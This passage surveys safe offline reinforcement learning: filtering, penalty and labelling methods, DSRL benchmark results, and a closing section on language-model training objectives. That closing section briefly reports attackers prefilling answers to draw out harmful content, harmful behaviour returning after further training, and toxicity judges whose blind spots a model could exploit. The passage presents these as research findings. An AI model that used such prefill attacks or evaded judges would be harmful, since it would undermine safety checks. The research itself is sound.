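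For the robot, CPQ gives the fast lane a value of 0 because its cost of 0.2 is above 0.05, so the policy always takes the slow lane and earns 6. CPQ cannot find the 25% mixture because it tests each action separately, while the limit applies to the average cost. Xu and colleagues also report that CPQ sometimes flagged familiar actions as unfamiliar, which made the policy too cautious and left its cost below the limit.

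COptiDICE, from Lee and colleagues, calculates how often the best permitted policy would take each action in each situation, divides that by how often the action occurs in the data, and uses the ratio as the action's weight in behaviour cloning. In the robot's record, each lane accounts for half of the trips, and the best permitted policy takes the fast lane a quarter of the time. Fast trips therefore get a weight of 0.5 and slow trips 1.5. This is a kind of partial filtering, with weights that come from the cost limit. In principle, a trip with an accident gets the same weight as a trip without one in the same lane.

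COptiDICE guards against underestimating the cost by replacing the estimate with an upper bound. It computes this bound by reweighting the data to make the policy's cost as high as possible, while staying within a set distance of the original data. If this raised the fast lane's estimated risk from 0.2 to 0.25, the robot would take that lane on 20% of trips and earn 6.8.

Lee and colleagues tested the upper bound on 10,000 small, randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the policy that produced the data had a cost of 0.11, COptiDICE generally met the limit. COptiDICE without the upper bound and the other methods they compared exceeded it, partly because they stayed close to unsafe data.

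The version for large problems calculates each weight from a single recorded outcome, which is exact only if an action always has the same result. In the robot example, the 40 lucky fast trips would get more weight than the ten accidents, and some of the bias from filtering would return.

Penalties can also be combined with labelling. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to produce a requested reward and cost, and adds a penalty based on learned critics for both. Its theoretical analysis assumes tasks with almost no randomness.

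### OSIL: imitating everything under a cost

All of these methods need a recorded reward and cost for every step. OSIL needs neither, and it is the purest example of imitating everything while penalizing cost. As described earlier, Burnwal and colleagues add α times a cost critic's estimate to the behaviour cloning loss on a large mixed dataset, and the critic's only evidence of danger is a few trajectories that someone has marked as bad. Imitation takes the place of reward, which they justify with a bound:

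J(π) ≥ J(π_U) − (2ε / (1 − γ)) × √D

J is a policy's expected reward, π_U is the policy that produced the mixed data, and D measures how far π departs from π_U in the situation where they differ most. The number ε is the most that one action can change the expected future reward. If the recorded drivers earned high rewards, a policy that stays close to them cannot earn much less. Because the largest difference is impractical to compute, OSIL reduces the average difference instead, which amounts to behaviour cloning. There is no such reason to imitate data with low rewards, which Burnwal and colleagues name as their main limitation.

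The cost model learns from comparisons. Training takes a short segment from a marked trajectory and another from the mixed data, usually five steps each. The model gives every step a cost between 0 and 1 and adds these up, with a small discount for later steps. If the totals are C_N for the marked segment and C_U for the mixed one, the loss is

−log [exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U))]

Totals of 3 and 1 give a loss of 0.13, and equal totals give 0.69. Some comparisons are wrong, because a marked trajectory may contain five harmless steps and the mixed data contain dangerous ones, so the method relies on marked segments being worse on average. Another loss gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations. Removing this loss raised costs on all tasks but one.

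The marked trajectories are also part of the mixed dataset, so the policy imitates them too. The weight of the opposing cost term is

α = ᾱ / average of exp(Q_c(recorded action) − Q_c(policy's action))

where ᾱ is a constant that the engineers choose. If the policy's actions look more expensive than the recorded ones by 1, α is 2.7 times ᾱ. If they look cheaper by 1, α is ᾱ divided by 2.7.

The cost limit κ does not appear in this formula, so a constant error in the critic cancels out and OSIL avoids the Lagrangian method's problem. But nothing steers the policy to a particular limit. The policy's safety depends on ᾱ, which Burnwal and colleagues set to 0.01 for some tasks and 0.005 for others. On the task where they varied ᾱ, the results were sensitive to its value, although an adaptive α gave lower costs than a fixed one.

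In the robot example, with a fixed α and a correct cost estimate, a policy trained with this loss takes the fast lane 25% of the time when α = 6.7 and 11% of the time when α = 20. No finite α brings the share to zero, because −log π grows without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero. If 10% of the recorded trips used a third lane that always led to an accident, and the other trips were safe, the policy would still choose that lane 1.3% of the time with α = 6.7, whereas BC-Safe would never choose it. Filtering is therefore better at eliminating an action that is always dangerous, while the penalty is better at reducing one that is dangerous only some of the time.

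Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks. In three of them, a walking, swimming or four-legged robot had to move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. In the other three, a simple wheeled robot had to circle an area, reach a series of goals or press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards. The mixed data contained every available trajectory with more than half of the maximum reward. The marked set contained 50 trajectories chosen at random from the 30% with the highest cost.

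They compared OSIL with four other methods:

- behaviour cloning on all the mixed data
- DWBC, which gives less weight to steps that resemble the marked trajectories
- a preference method, which learns a score that ranks mixed trajectories above marked ones and uses it to weight behaviour cloning
- SafeDICE, an earlier method for the same kind of data

Averaged over the six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best of these, with similar rewards. On the cost scale used for this comparison, 0 is the cost of a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true rewards and costs, and 1 is the maximum cost. The scale measures how close each method came to a policy trained with full information, not whether the policy met a given κ.

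The learned cost was often a good substitute for the true one. When Burnwal and colleagues gave OSIL the true costs, the results on the speed-limit tasks hardly changed. On the circling task, the true costs gave a better policy. On the goal and button tasks, the learned costs led to safe policies with lower rewards.

On the circling task, OSIL's performance worsened gradually as the marked set shrank from 50 trajectories to 20, 10 and 5, though it remained ahead of the other methods at every size. A smaller set leaves out some kinds of dangerous behaviour, so the cost model has no direct evidence against them. Burnwal and colleagues varied the set size on only one task, so the rate of decline may differ elsewhere. OSIL still led when 20% of the marked trajectories were ordinary ones with the wrong label, but its results worsened as that share rose to 50%.

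In a harder test, both datasets included trajectories with low rewards, and no method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. A robot can earn a low reward by standing still, going in circles or driving the wrong way, so the 50 marked trajectories had to represent many kinds of failure, and dangerous behaviour made up too little of the set.

### What SafeDICE and SafeMIL assume

Other methods for marked examples make stronger assumptions about the mixed data. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) assume in *SafeDICE* that it comes from two sources, a good policy and a bad one. If the bad policy produced an unknown share q of the data, subtracting that share should leave the good behaviour:

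good = (mixed − q × bad) / (1 − q)

Each term stands for how often a situation and action occur together. Jang and colleagues considered the more direct approach of pushing the policy as far as possible from the bad data, but rejected it as unstable because the distance has no upper limit. SafeDICE instead sets q to the largest value that leaves no negative frequencies, then uses the result to weight behaviour cloning.

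This works well if the bad policy often does something that the good policy almost never does. Otherwise, SafeDICE can subtract too much. Suppose the robot's bad drivers always take the fast lane, and the good drivers take it 25% of the time. If a third of the trips come from bad drivers, half of all trips use the fast lane. SafeDICE can subtract up to half of the data before the frequency of fast trips reaches zero, so it sets q to 0.5 instead of one third. The cloned policy then never takes the fast lane, although the good drivers sometimes did, but in this example the error only lowers the reward.

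Burnwal and colleagues object that real trajectories do not divide neatly into safe and dangerous ones. In their tests, whose mixed data included intermediate costs, SafeDICE did about as well as cloning everything on most tasks. Their own earlier method has a similar restriction. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) learn a cost model by comparing groups of trajectories. A group drawn from the marked data contains only bad trajectories. A group of K trajectories from the mixed data contains at least one good one with probability

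1 − (1 − g)^K

where g is the share of good trajectories. Even if g is only 5%, a group of 128 contains a good trajectory 99.9% of the time. The model learns to give the marked group the higher average cost.

The presence of a good trajectory in the mixed data implies a lower average cost only if all bad trajectories have similar costs. If some bad trajectories in the mixed data are much worse than the marked ones, a single good trajectory may not bring the average below that of the marked data. OSIL drops this requirement and assumes only that marked trajectories tend to have higher costs.

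SafeMIL uses its cost model to give each trajectory a weight that shrinks exponentially as its estimated cost rises, then trains the policy to imitate the weighted data. This is a soft filter, with no cost critic and no penalty on the policy's own actions. It can favour safer trajectories over more dangerous ones, but it does not estimate what will happen when the policy departs from them.

In tests on the same six tasks, SafeMIL had the lowest cost on the three speed-limit tasks and the goal task. On the circling task, its cost was 39 above a reference policy trained with full information, while a preference method's cost was only 5 above. The mixed data in these tests came only from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the available trajectories, which suited the method's assumptions. OSIL's published comparison does not include SafeMIL, so the similar factors the papers report,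 2.8 and 3.7, can't be used to judge which method is safer.

A newer method, described in *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), uses different examples: a few safe but possibly slow demonstrations, a few fast but possibly unsafe ones, and a larger unlabelled set. It trains the policy to imitate the fast demonstrations as closely as possible using only actions that also appear in the safe demonstrations. This restricts which actions the policy may take but not how often it takes them, so the policy does not have to copy the slowness of the safe demonstrations. The safety proof covers an ideal policy, but the trained policy can still give some probability to forbidden actions.

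The proof also requires each action in the safe demonstrations to be safe, which a limit on average cost does not ensure. Drivers who take the robot's fast lane on 25% of trips meet an average cost limit of 0.05. If they supply the safe demonstrations, the fast lane counts as permitted, and a policy that imitates faster drivers may take it on every trip, which would raise its average cost to four times the limit.

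## Results in robot control and simulated driving

BC-Safe imitates lucky outcomes and discards useful data, while a penalty works well only if its cost critic is accurate. Theory does not settle which problem is worse in practice. Most of the experimental evidence comes from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023 and researchers were still using in late 2026.

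### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL contains 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium has 21 of them. In 16 of these, a simple wheeled or sliding robot must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. The other five are speed-limit tasks for walking and swimming robots, like those used to test OSIL. Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight shorter tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot moves along a track or in a circle. MetaDrive has nine driving tasks, which combine easy, medium and hard roads with three densities of traffic.

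To create the data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms on each task under a range of cost limits and recorded the trajectories. They then thinned out those with nearly the same reward and cost, which left more than 75,000, with behaviour ranging from very cautious to very reckless.

Researchers train each method for three cost limits, with three random seeds per limit, and run every policy for 20 episodes. On the reward scale, 0 is the lowest total reward recorded for the task and 1 is the highest. Costs are normalized so that a score above 1 means the policy is unsafe.

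The published cost is an average over the three limits, so it can hide which limits a policy meets. A policy that incurs a cost of 20 whatever the limit would score 2, 1 and 0.5 against limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its average of 1.17 counts as unsafe, although the policy meets two of the three limits. Scores of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.3 average 0.9, which counts as safe, although the policy exceeds the tightest limit by 80%.

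### Filtering and penalties in 2023

Liu and colleagues' 2023 results cover 23 representative tasks: 15 from Safety-Gymnasium, five from Bullet-Safety-Gym and three from MetaDrive. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is the labelling method, while BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE rely on estimates of cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | Driving reward | Driving cost |
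|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.57 | 3.35 | 0.49 | 2.09 |
| BC-Safe | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| CDT | 0.48 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.41 | 2.88 | 0.70 | 3.70 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| CPQ | 0.36 | 3.15 | 0.17 | 1.03 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| COptiDICE | 0.23 | 1.54 | 0.44 | 2.86 | 0.55 | 2.22 |

BC-Safe was the only method in the table whose average cost was below the limit in both robot simulators. On Safety-Gymnasium, filtering the data before cloning cut the average cost by about three quarters and the reward by about a fifth. BCQ-Lag and CPQ, which were designed to keep cost within the limit, had higher average costs there than cloning all the data.

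A few very bad results inflate these averages. BCQ-Lag's cost was 18.21 on HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit. Without that task, its average falls from 2.88 to 1.78, still far above the limit. CPQ's costs were 9.66 and 12.51 on two tasks in which a car presses buttons. In the driving tasks, it incurred almost no cost but scored below the lowest reward on record, which suggests the car hardly drove. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in the estimated cost.

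BC-Safe's average cost of 1.20 on the driving tasks comes mostly from one failure. It scored 0.14 and 0.21 on two tasks but 3.25 on the third, a hard road with sparse traffic. Cloning the whole dataset gave a cost of 1.80 on that road, so the filtered policy was less safe there. The cause is unclear. The filter may have removed examples of recovering from mistakes, but BC-Safe stayed within the limit on the same road with more traffic.

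Gong and colleagues later published results for all 38 tasks. For the tasks in the 2023 table, their figures are nearly identical to the table's. Over all nine driving tasks, BC-Safe has an average cost of 0.58 and an average reward of 0.18. In their per-task results, BC-Safe met the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, CDT on 21, CPQ on 20, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE on eight each, and BC-All on seven. CPQ's 20 include all nine driving tasks, where it earned no reward.

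Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Most methods had lower costs when trained on more trajectories. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount, while CDT performed well even with sparse data. They also relabelled some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. CPQ's reward then fell sharply on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and its cost rose. Mislabelled trajectories are a problem for filtering too, because they pass the filter and the policy then imitates them.

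### Labelling trajectories with reward and cost

CDT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each recent step, it receives the reward still to be earned, the cost still allowed, the situation and the action taken. From this sequence it predicts the next action. In training, the two targets are the total reward and cost recorded over the rest of the trajectory. In use, the operator sets the initial targets, and the program subtracts the reward and cost of each step from them. For example, a reward target of 80 and a cost target of 10 become 78 and 9 after a step that brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.

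The reward and cost targets can be incompatible. Suppose the operator requests a reward of 90 at a cost of 10, but no recorded trajectory with a cost of 10 or less earned more than 70. The policy might then aim for the reward and ignore the cost. Liu and colleagues address this by adding relabelled copies of trajectories to the training data. In this example, they would copy the safe trajectory that earned 70 and label the copy as if it had earned 90 at a cost of 10. Training on such copies teaches the policy to prioritize the cost target when it cannot meet both. CDT also predicts a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, which makes it less prone to systematic errors.

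In their own comparison, on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10, CDT had an average reward of 82.99 (on a scale that runs to 100 instead of 1) and a normalized cost of 0.72. BC-Safe had a reward of 71.04 and a cost of 0.39. These were the only main methods to meet the limit on every task. BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE had average costs between 2.67 and 2.96.

About half of CDT's advantage in reward comes from one task, in which a drone flies along a track. CDT scored 63.64 on it and BC-Safe scored 32.73. On the easiest task, in which a car drives along a track, CDT scored 99.0 and BC-Safe scored 97.2.

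The extra techniques were necessary for safety. A standard transformer with an added cost label achieved a reward of 86.37, higher than CDT's, but its cost was 4.42 times the permitted level. Removing the relabelled copies from CDT raised its cost to 1.54 times that level, and making it predict single actions raised it to 4.55 times. A policy trained on correctly labelled unsafe trajectories can therefore still behave unsafely when the operator asks for safe behaviour.

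CDT's safety record did not carry over to the larger benchmark, where it met the limit on ten fewer tasks than BC-Safe. Its average reward was higher, but part of that reward came from policies that broke the limit. Gong and colleagues point out that two unsafe policies account for much of its reward in the driving tasks. Without them, its average reward falls from 0.42 to 0.29.

CDT still has the advantage of an adjustable limit. When Liu and colleagues raised the requested cost, the actual cost rose too but stayed below it. The actual cost levelled off once the requested cost exceeded the highest cost in the data. However, the robot has to measure its reward and cost after every step during operation so that the program can update the targets. A policy trained with BC-Safe doesn't need these measurements.

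### Filtering before ordinary offline learning

BC-Safe combines a filter with imitation, but a filter can also precede reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested this on the Ant-Run and Drone-Run tasks. They removed only the trajectories that broke the cost limit and had higher rewards than trajectories right at the limit. Unsafe trajectories with low rewards stayed in the data.

In the full Drone-Run data, the best unsafe trajectory outscored the best safe one by 28% of the highest reward. After filtering, the best safe trajectory led by 10%, so Liu and colleagues expected even a reward-seeking algorithm with no cost term to behave safely.

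They trained three such algorithms: BCQ without its Lagrangian addition; BEAR, which also keeps its actions close to the recorded ones; and the Decision Transformer, CDT's predecessor, which takes only a reward target. The table gives averages over the two tasks.

| Algorithm | Reward, full data | Cost, full data | Reward, filtered data | Cost, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 79.0 | 4.20 | 62.5 | 0.85 |
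| BEAR | 66.6 | 1.08 | 58.7 | 0.28 |
| Decision Transformer | 72.6 | 3.58 | 72.6 | 0.97 |

All three average costs fell below the limit, and the Decision Transformer lost no reward on average. But BCQ still exceeded the limit on Ant-Run, with a cost of 1.19, and the Decision Transformer narrowly exceeded it on Drone-Run, with a cost of 1.03.

As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that the learner cannot find an unsafe way to earn more reward than the best recorded safe trajectory. Strong learners sometimes can. In the main CDT comparison, the transformer with a plain cost label slightly beat the highest recorded reward on the car-running task, at almost 12 times the permitted cost. That policy had trained on unfiltered data, but it shows that a learner can exceed the best recorded reward, and an algorithm with no cost term has no penalty to discourage unsafe ways of doing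 so.

### Stronger filters and a penalty on whole trajectories

Two later methods do better than BC-Safe on the full benchmark. One of them keeps the unsafe trajectories and the other discards them.

TraC, the trajectory classifier of Gong and colleagues, starts from a clone of the whole dataset, written π_ref. It then gives each trajectory a score:

ψ(τ) = Σ γᵗ × α × log[π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

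Here α is a positive constant and γ discounts later steps. The score ψ is positive if the new policy makes the trajectory more likely than the clone does, and negative if the new policy makes it less likely. The sigmoid function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes −log σ(ψ) for desirable trajectories, which are the safe ones with the highest rewards, and −log(1 − σ(ψ)) for undesirable ones, which include every unsafe trajectory.

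Suppose α is 0.2, there is no discount, and the new policy doubles the probability of each action in a ten-step trajectory. The score is then 1.39 and σ is 0.8. The loss is 0.22 if the trajectory is desirable and 1.61 if it is not. As an undesirable trajectory becomes very unlikely, its loss approaches zero, so training does little to reduce its probability further.

TraC met the limit on 34 of the 38 tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium, its average reward was 0.40 and its cost 0.92, compared with 0.34 and 0.75 for BC-Safe. In the driving tasks, its average reward was 0.53, compared with 0.18 for BC-Safe, at about the same cost.

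Gong and colleagues also trained TraC on the desirable and undesirable trajectories separately, which is a fairly direct test of what unsafe examples contribute. On three tasks, training on only the desirable trajectories gave high rewards and relatively low costs. Training on only the undesirable ones gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because the policy learned what to avoid but had no examples of what to do instead. Training on both worked best, so the unsafe examples helped, but mainly as an addition to good ones.

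Without the starting clone, the average reward on the Bullet tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. With a uniform reference in place of the clone, the reward held, but the cost on the four-legged robot's circling task rose from 0.98 to 4.73.

B2R is a filter. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, delete every trajectory over the limit and train a transformer similar to CDT on the rest. They change the cost labels first, because few recorded trajectories cost almost exactly κ, and a policy asked for a cost of κ would have little to imitate. The new label at each step is

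cost still to come + (κ − C(τ))

With κ = 10, a trajectory with a total cost of 4 starts with a label of 10 and ends with a label of 6. All safe trajectories now start with the same label, so a request for a cost of 10 matches all of them. The reward labels do not change, and the operator can still request a high reward.

B2R met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. On Safety-Gymnasium its average cost was 0.73, almost the same as BC-Safe's, but its reward was higher, at 0.42 compared with 0.34. Neither method trains on any unsafe trajectory, so the missing data cannot be the only reason for BC-Safe's low reward. Cloning probably also lowers the reward by giving mediocre safe trajectories as much influence as excellent ones. B2R also has a more powerful network that uses earlier steps, so the labels may not explain all of its advantage.

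Engineers can also generate data instead of deleting it. Yao, Cen and colleagues developed OASIS, which uses a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) to produce synthetic data closer to the safe, high-reward behaviour they want.

### States from which safety is still possible

The methods described so far evaluate a policy or a trajectory by its total cost. A newer group first checks whether the robot can still avoid a violation. If a car needs 30 metres to stop, it can still stop in time when it is 50 metres from a red light, but at 20 metres no action can prevent the violation, even though the car has not yet broken any rule. Researchers call the first situation feasible and the second infeasible.

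FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues presented in 2024, estimates this from recorded data. FOCAL, which *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes in November 2026, uses the same kind of estimate. Each situation gets a hazard of −1 if it incurs no cost and 25 if it does. The value of a situation is the worst hazard still to come under the best possible policy:

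V(s) = min over policies of the largest hazard on the way from s

A situation is feasible if V is zero or less. A second estimate, Q(s, a), gives the same quantity after a particular action. Both methods train the policy to maximize reward in feasible situations and to reduce violations in infeasible ones.

FOCAL combines filtering with a penalty. It sorts every recorded step by the two estimates and treats each kind of step differently.

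| Situation | Recorded action | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Safe | Imitate it, with a shift towards higher estimated reward |
| Feasible | Unsafe | Drop it |
| Infeasible | Unsafe | Imitate it, with a shift towards a smaller estimated violation |
| Infeasible | Safe | Drop it, because the estimates contradict each other |

If a is the recorded action and â is the policy's action, the loss is ‖a − â‖² − λᵣ × (estimated reward of â) in the first case and ‖a − â‖² + λₕ × Q(s, â) in the third. FOCAL also includes a term that keeps the network's internal variables close to a standard distribution.

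Deleting unsafe actions makes sense in feasible situations, where better actions exist and the data may contain them. In infeasible situations, every action is estimated to end in a violation, so it makes sense to keep the unsafe ones. Without them, the policy would have no guidance on how to limit the damage.

In the delivery robot example, the fast lane leads to a hazard of 25 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, so with almost no discount its estimated value is 0.2 × 25 − 0.8 × 1 = 4.2. The slow lane's value is −1. The starting point is therefore feasible, but the fast lane is unsafe. FOCAL drops all 50 fast trips, including the 40 that avoided the hazard by luck, which BC-Safe would imitate. As a result, the policy always takes the slow lane.

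With 25 as the chosen value, the fast lane in this example would count as safe if it caused an accident on fewer than one trip in 26, because the average hazard would then be below zero. The calculation doesn't use the cost limit κ, so the method can be stricter or looser than the limit requires.

FOCAL uses critics to decide which steps to delete, so its filter can make the same kind of mistakes as a penalty, but it is designed to limit the effect of these mistakes on the policy. FISOR imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage over the alternatives. In a typical setup of this kind with an exponent scale of 1, overestimating an action's advantage by two units multiplies its weight by 7.4. FOCAL instead shifts the recorded action by an amount proportional to the slope of the estimate. When the researchers replaced this step with exponential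 weights on two tasks, the policy's cost fluctuated more and exceeded the limit several times during training.

FOCAL's published comparison covers 26 DSRL tasks. The cost limit, κ, is 10 on Safety-Gymnasium and 5 on the other two simulators. A tight limit makes policies that ignore it look worse, because halving κ doubles their normalized cost. The comparison includes LSPC, which first learns a deliberately cautious policy from the data (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

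| Method | Safety-Gymnasium reward | Safety-Gymnasium cost | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | Driving reward | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.49 | 7.67 | 0.72 | 10.58 | 0.40 | 3.21 |
| CDT | 0.61 | 3.65 | 0.63 | 2.09 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 | 12.58 | 0.71 | 10.63 | 0.59 | 7.48 |
| CPQ | 0.05 | 11.51 | 0.32 | 5.28 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32 | 6.96 | 0.55 | 7.64 | 0.63 | 10.26 |
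| LSPC | 0.49 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FISOR and FOCAL are the only methods that kept cost within the limit on all 26 tasks. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR in both robot simulators. In the driving tasks, it earned about the same reward but had a higher cost. FOCAL was also much faster, taking 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps on one walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR, whose diffusion policy refines each action repeatedly.

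FOCAL sometimes stayed within the limit but performed the task poorly. It scored −0.01 and 0.00 on the two tasks in which a car presses buttons. On the swimming task it scored 0.13, while LSPC scored 0.62 and also stayed within the limit.

FOCAL's safety also depends on how it chooses actions after training. At each step the policy proposes several actions, 16 in one set of tests. The program discards those that the critic rates as unsafe and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none passes, it takes the least hazardous. Near danger, the policy also draws its proposals from a narrower range. On a task in which a car has to reach goals, the cost was 0.80 with this adjustment and at least 1.36 with each of three fixed ranges, although the training and the check on proposals were the same. The tests of FOCAL's components in the main text all keep the rule for dropping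 steps, so they do not show how much that rule adds to safety.

The comparison also leaves out BC-Safe, the simplest competitor. Gong et al. and Su et al. report BC-Safe's results only as averages over three limits. The closest evidence comes from Haroon and Fleming, who found that BC-Safe produced safe policies on 12 of 15 tasks with limits of 20 or 25. A limit of 5 or 10 leaves fewer trajectories to imitate and less room for copying errors, so BC-Safe may do worse at those limits. It is therefore too early to conclude that critics are necessary under tight limits. The FOCAL results do show that a method with critics can be reliable, which the 2023 results gave little reason to expect.

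### Limits of the simulated evidence

In DSRL, the simulator records the correct cost of every step, so a filter needs no separate labelling and a cost critic trains on exact data. A company with a million hours of driving footage would first have to decide what counts as unsafe and then find it. The test with mislabelled trajectories suggests that labelling mistakes can do a lot of damage, but Liu and colleagues chose the mistakes in that test themselves, and real ones may be harder to spot or more systematic.

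The data are also unusually helpful to both methods. Algorithms produced them under many different cost limits, and the thinning kept them varied, so BC-Safe usually has plenty of safe trajectories and the critics have plenty of accidents to learn from. Real records tend to be lopsided. Recordings of careful drivers contain few collisions to estimate danger from, and filtering a record of mostly reckless behaviour would leave little to train on. Chance plays a large part in some of the tasks, and Liu and colleagues report that CDT struggled with the complex ones among them, but it is unclear from the scores how much lucky trajectories contributed.

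Benchmark researchers can run a trained policy in the simulator, see that it fails and change the settings, even though offline learning is meant to avoid new trials. Gong and colleagues used different settings for each simulator, including different shares of the safe data, while Liu and colleagues used the same settings for CDT on all tasks. Engineers who cannot test a policy safely would have to choose the settings without this feedback. That would probably affect the penalty methods most badly, since their results vary most from task to task.

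These tests are too small to reliably detect rare accidents. Each published FOCAL score is based on 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. A policy that has an accident in one of every 20 episodes would complete 60 episodes without one about 5% of the time. A score of 0.00 therefore cannot rule out an accident rate that would be intolerable for a delivery robot or a car. Average cost is also a poor measure of severity, because one long violation and many brief ones can add up to the same total.

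The same cost function labels the training data and scores the finished policy, so a policy can get a perfect score while doing harm that the function does not measure. Liu and colleagues say their metrics leave out conditions such as changing environments and deliberate attacks, and they call for more varied data, ideally from the real world.

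## The same choice in language-model training objectives

Text comes without the exact costs that DSRL's simulators record. A web page may contain a threat or a home address, but nobody has measured the harm it did. Engineers therefore need a judge, usually another trained model, to score the text.

Korbak and colleagues used a different automated tool to score text in each of their three tasks. For offensive text, they used toxicity estimates from Detoxify, a small network trained on human-labelled online comments. Because those comments were short, they split their documents into sentences before scoring them. For personal details, they used a program that combines pattern matching with a network that recognizes names. Only the third task, Python style, had an exact scorer, a program that checks code against the official style guide. They scored the finished models with the same tools,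 so a model that had learned to be offensive in ways Detoxify misses would have looked safe.

Judges can also measure something other than what engineers intend. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studies classifiers that select high-quality text for training and concludes that what they measure as quality is close to similarity in style and subject.

Luck matters less with text. The delivery robot's filter kept 40 risky trips because they happened to end well, but whether a sentence contains an insult does not depend on what happens next. Errors in filtering text come instead from the judge, and any insult it misses enters the training data as a good example.

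The largest difference is that text teaches facts as well as conduct. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. An assistant should know about the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Deleting the documents that contain it removes that knowledge along with the bad example.

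*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) measures this conflict in an invented medical world, where the text describes which compounds cause which outcomes. Telling a user how to cause a harmful outcome counts as unsafe, but warning that a compound has a harmful effect does not. Small models trained without the unsafe text could still work out the answers from the warnings. Attackers who wrote the first words of the answer succeeded 30.6% of the time. After further training on harmless data, the models gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time. Deleting every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

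### Korbak and colleagues' objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared plain imitation with five objectives that use the judge's score. They divide each document into segments, which are sentences of prose or lines of code. R(xᵢ) is the score of segment xᵢ, with higher scores for better text, and t is a threshold. Training maximizes one of these sums over the segments of each document:

- Plain likelihood: Σ log π(xᵢ | earlier text).
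- Filtering: the same sum if the document's average score is above t, and zero otherwise.
- Labelling, which they call conditional training: Σ log π(cᵢ, xᵢ | earlier text and labels), where the label cᵢ is "good" if R(xᵢ) is at least t and "bad" otherwise.
- Unlikelihood: log π(xᵢ | earlier text) for each good segment, plus α × Σ log(1 − π(token | earlier text)) over the tokens of each bad one.
- Reward-weighted regression: Σ exp(R(xᵢ)/β) × log π(xᵢ | earlier text).
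- Advantage-weighted regression: the same idea, but the exponent uses R(xᵢ) − V, where V is the score that the model itself predicts at each token. A second term trains this prediction.

The two weighted objectives are soft filters, and with the published settings they filtered only weakly. For toxicity, R is minus the estimated probability that a sentence is toxic, and β was 1 in reward-weighted regression. A sentence with an estimated probability of 1 therefore kept exp(−1), or 37%, of the weight of a clean one. For personal details, R is minus the number of details per character and β was 10, so a 50-character sentence containing an email address kept 99.8% of its weight.

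The models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) each. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The training data were 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, for the first two tasks and 1.5 million Python files from GitHub for the third. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each objective and task.

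To measure unwanted output, the researchers generated 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and averaged the judge's scores. They measured capability by how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, or its coding counterpart Codex. They also used standard tests, including predicting the last word of a passage and solving programming problems.

For the adversarial tests, another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output. In each of ten rounds, it received the most successful prompts so far as examples and wrote 20 new ones.

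| Objective | Unwanted output | Capability | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Lowest on code style, second-lowest or better on the other tasks | Furthest from the large model on personal details and code | Among the most robust |
| Labelling | Lowest on toxicity and personal details | Close to plain likelihood on prose, weaker on code | Among the most robust |
| Unlikelihood | Much lower on toxicity, slightly lower on the other tasks | Very poor word prediction on the toxicity task, lowest scores on programming problems | Most robust on toxicity, least robust on personal details |
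| Both weighted objectives | Slightly lower | Clearly reduced | More robust than plain likelihood |

Labelling reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 under plain likelihood to 0.0011, about a thirteenth as high. It was also slightly better than plain likelihood at predicting the last word of a passage. Its samples were somewhat less varied, but none of the objectives made the output seriously repetitive.

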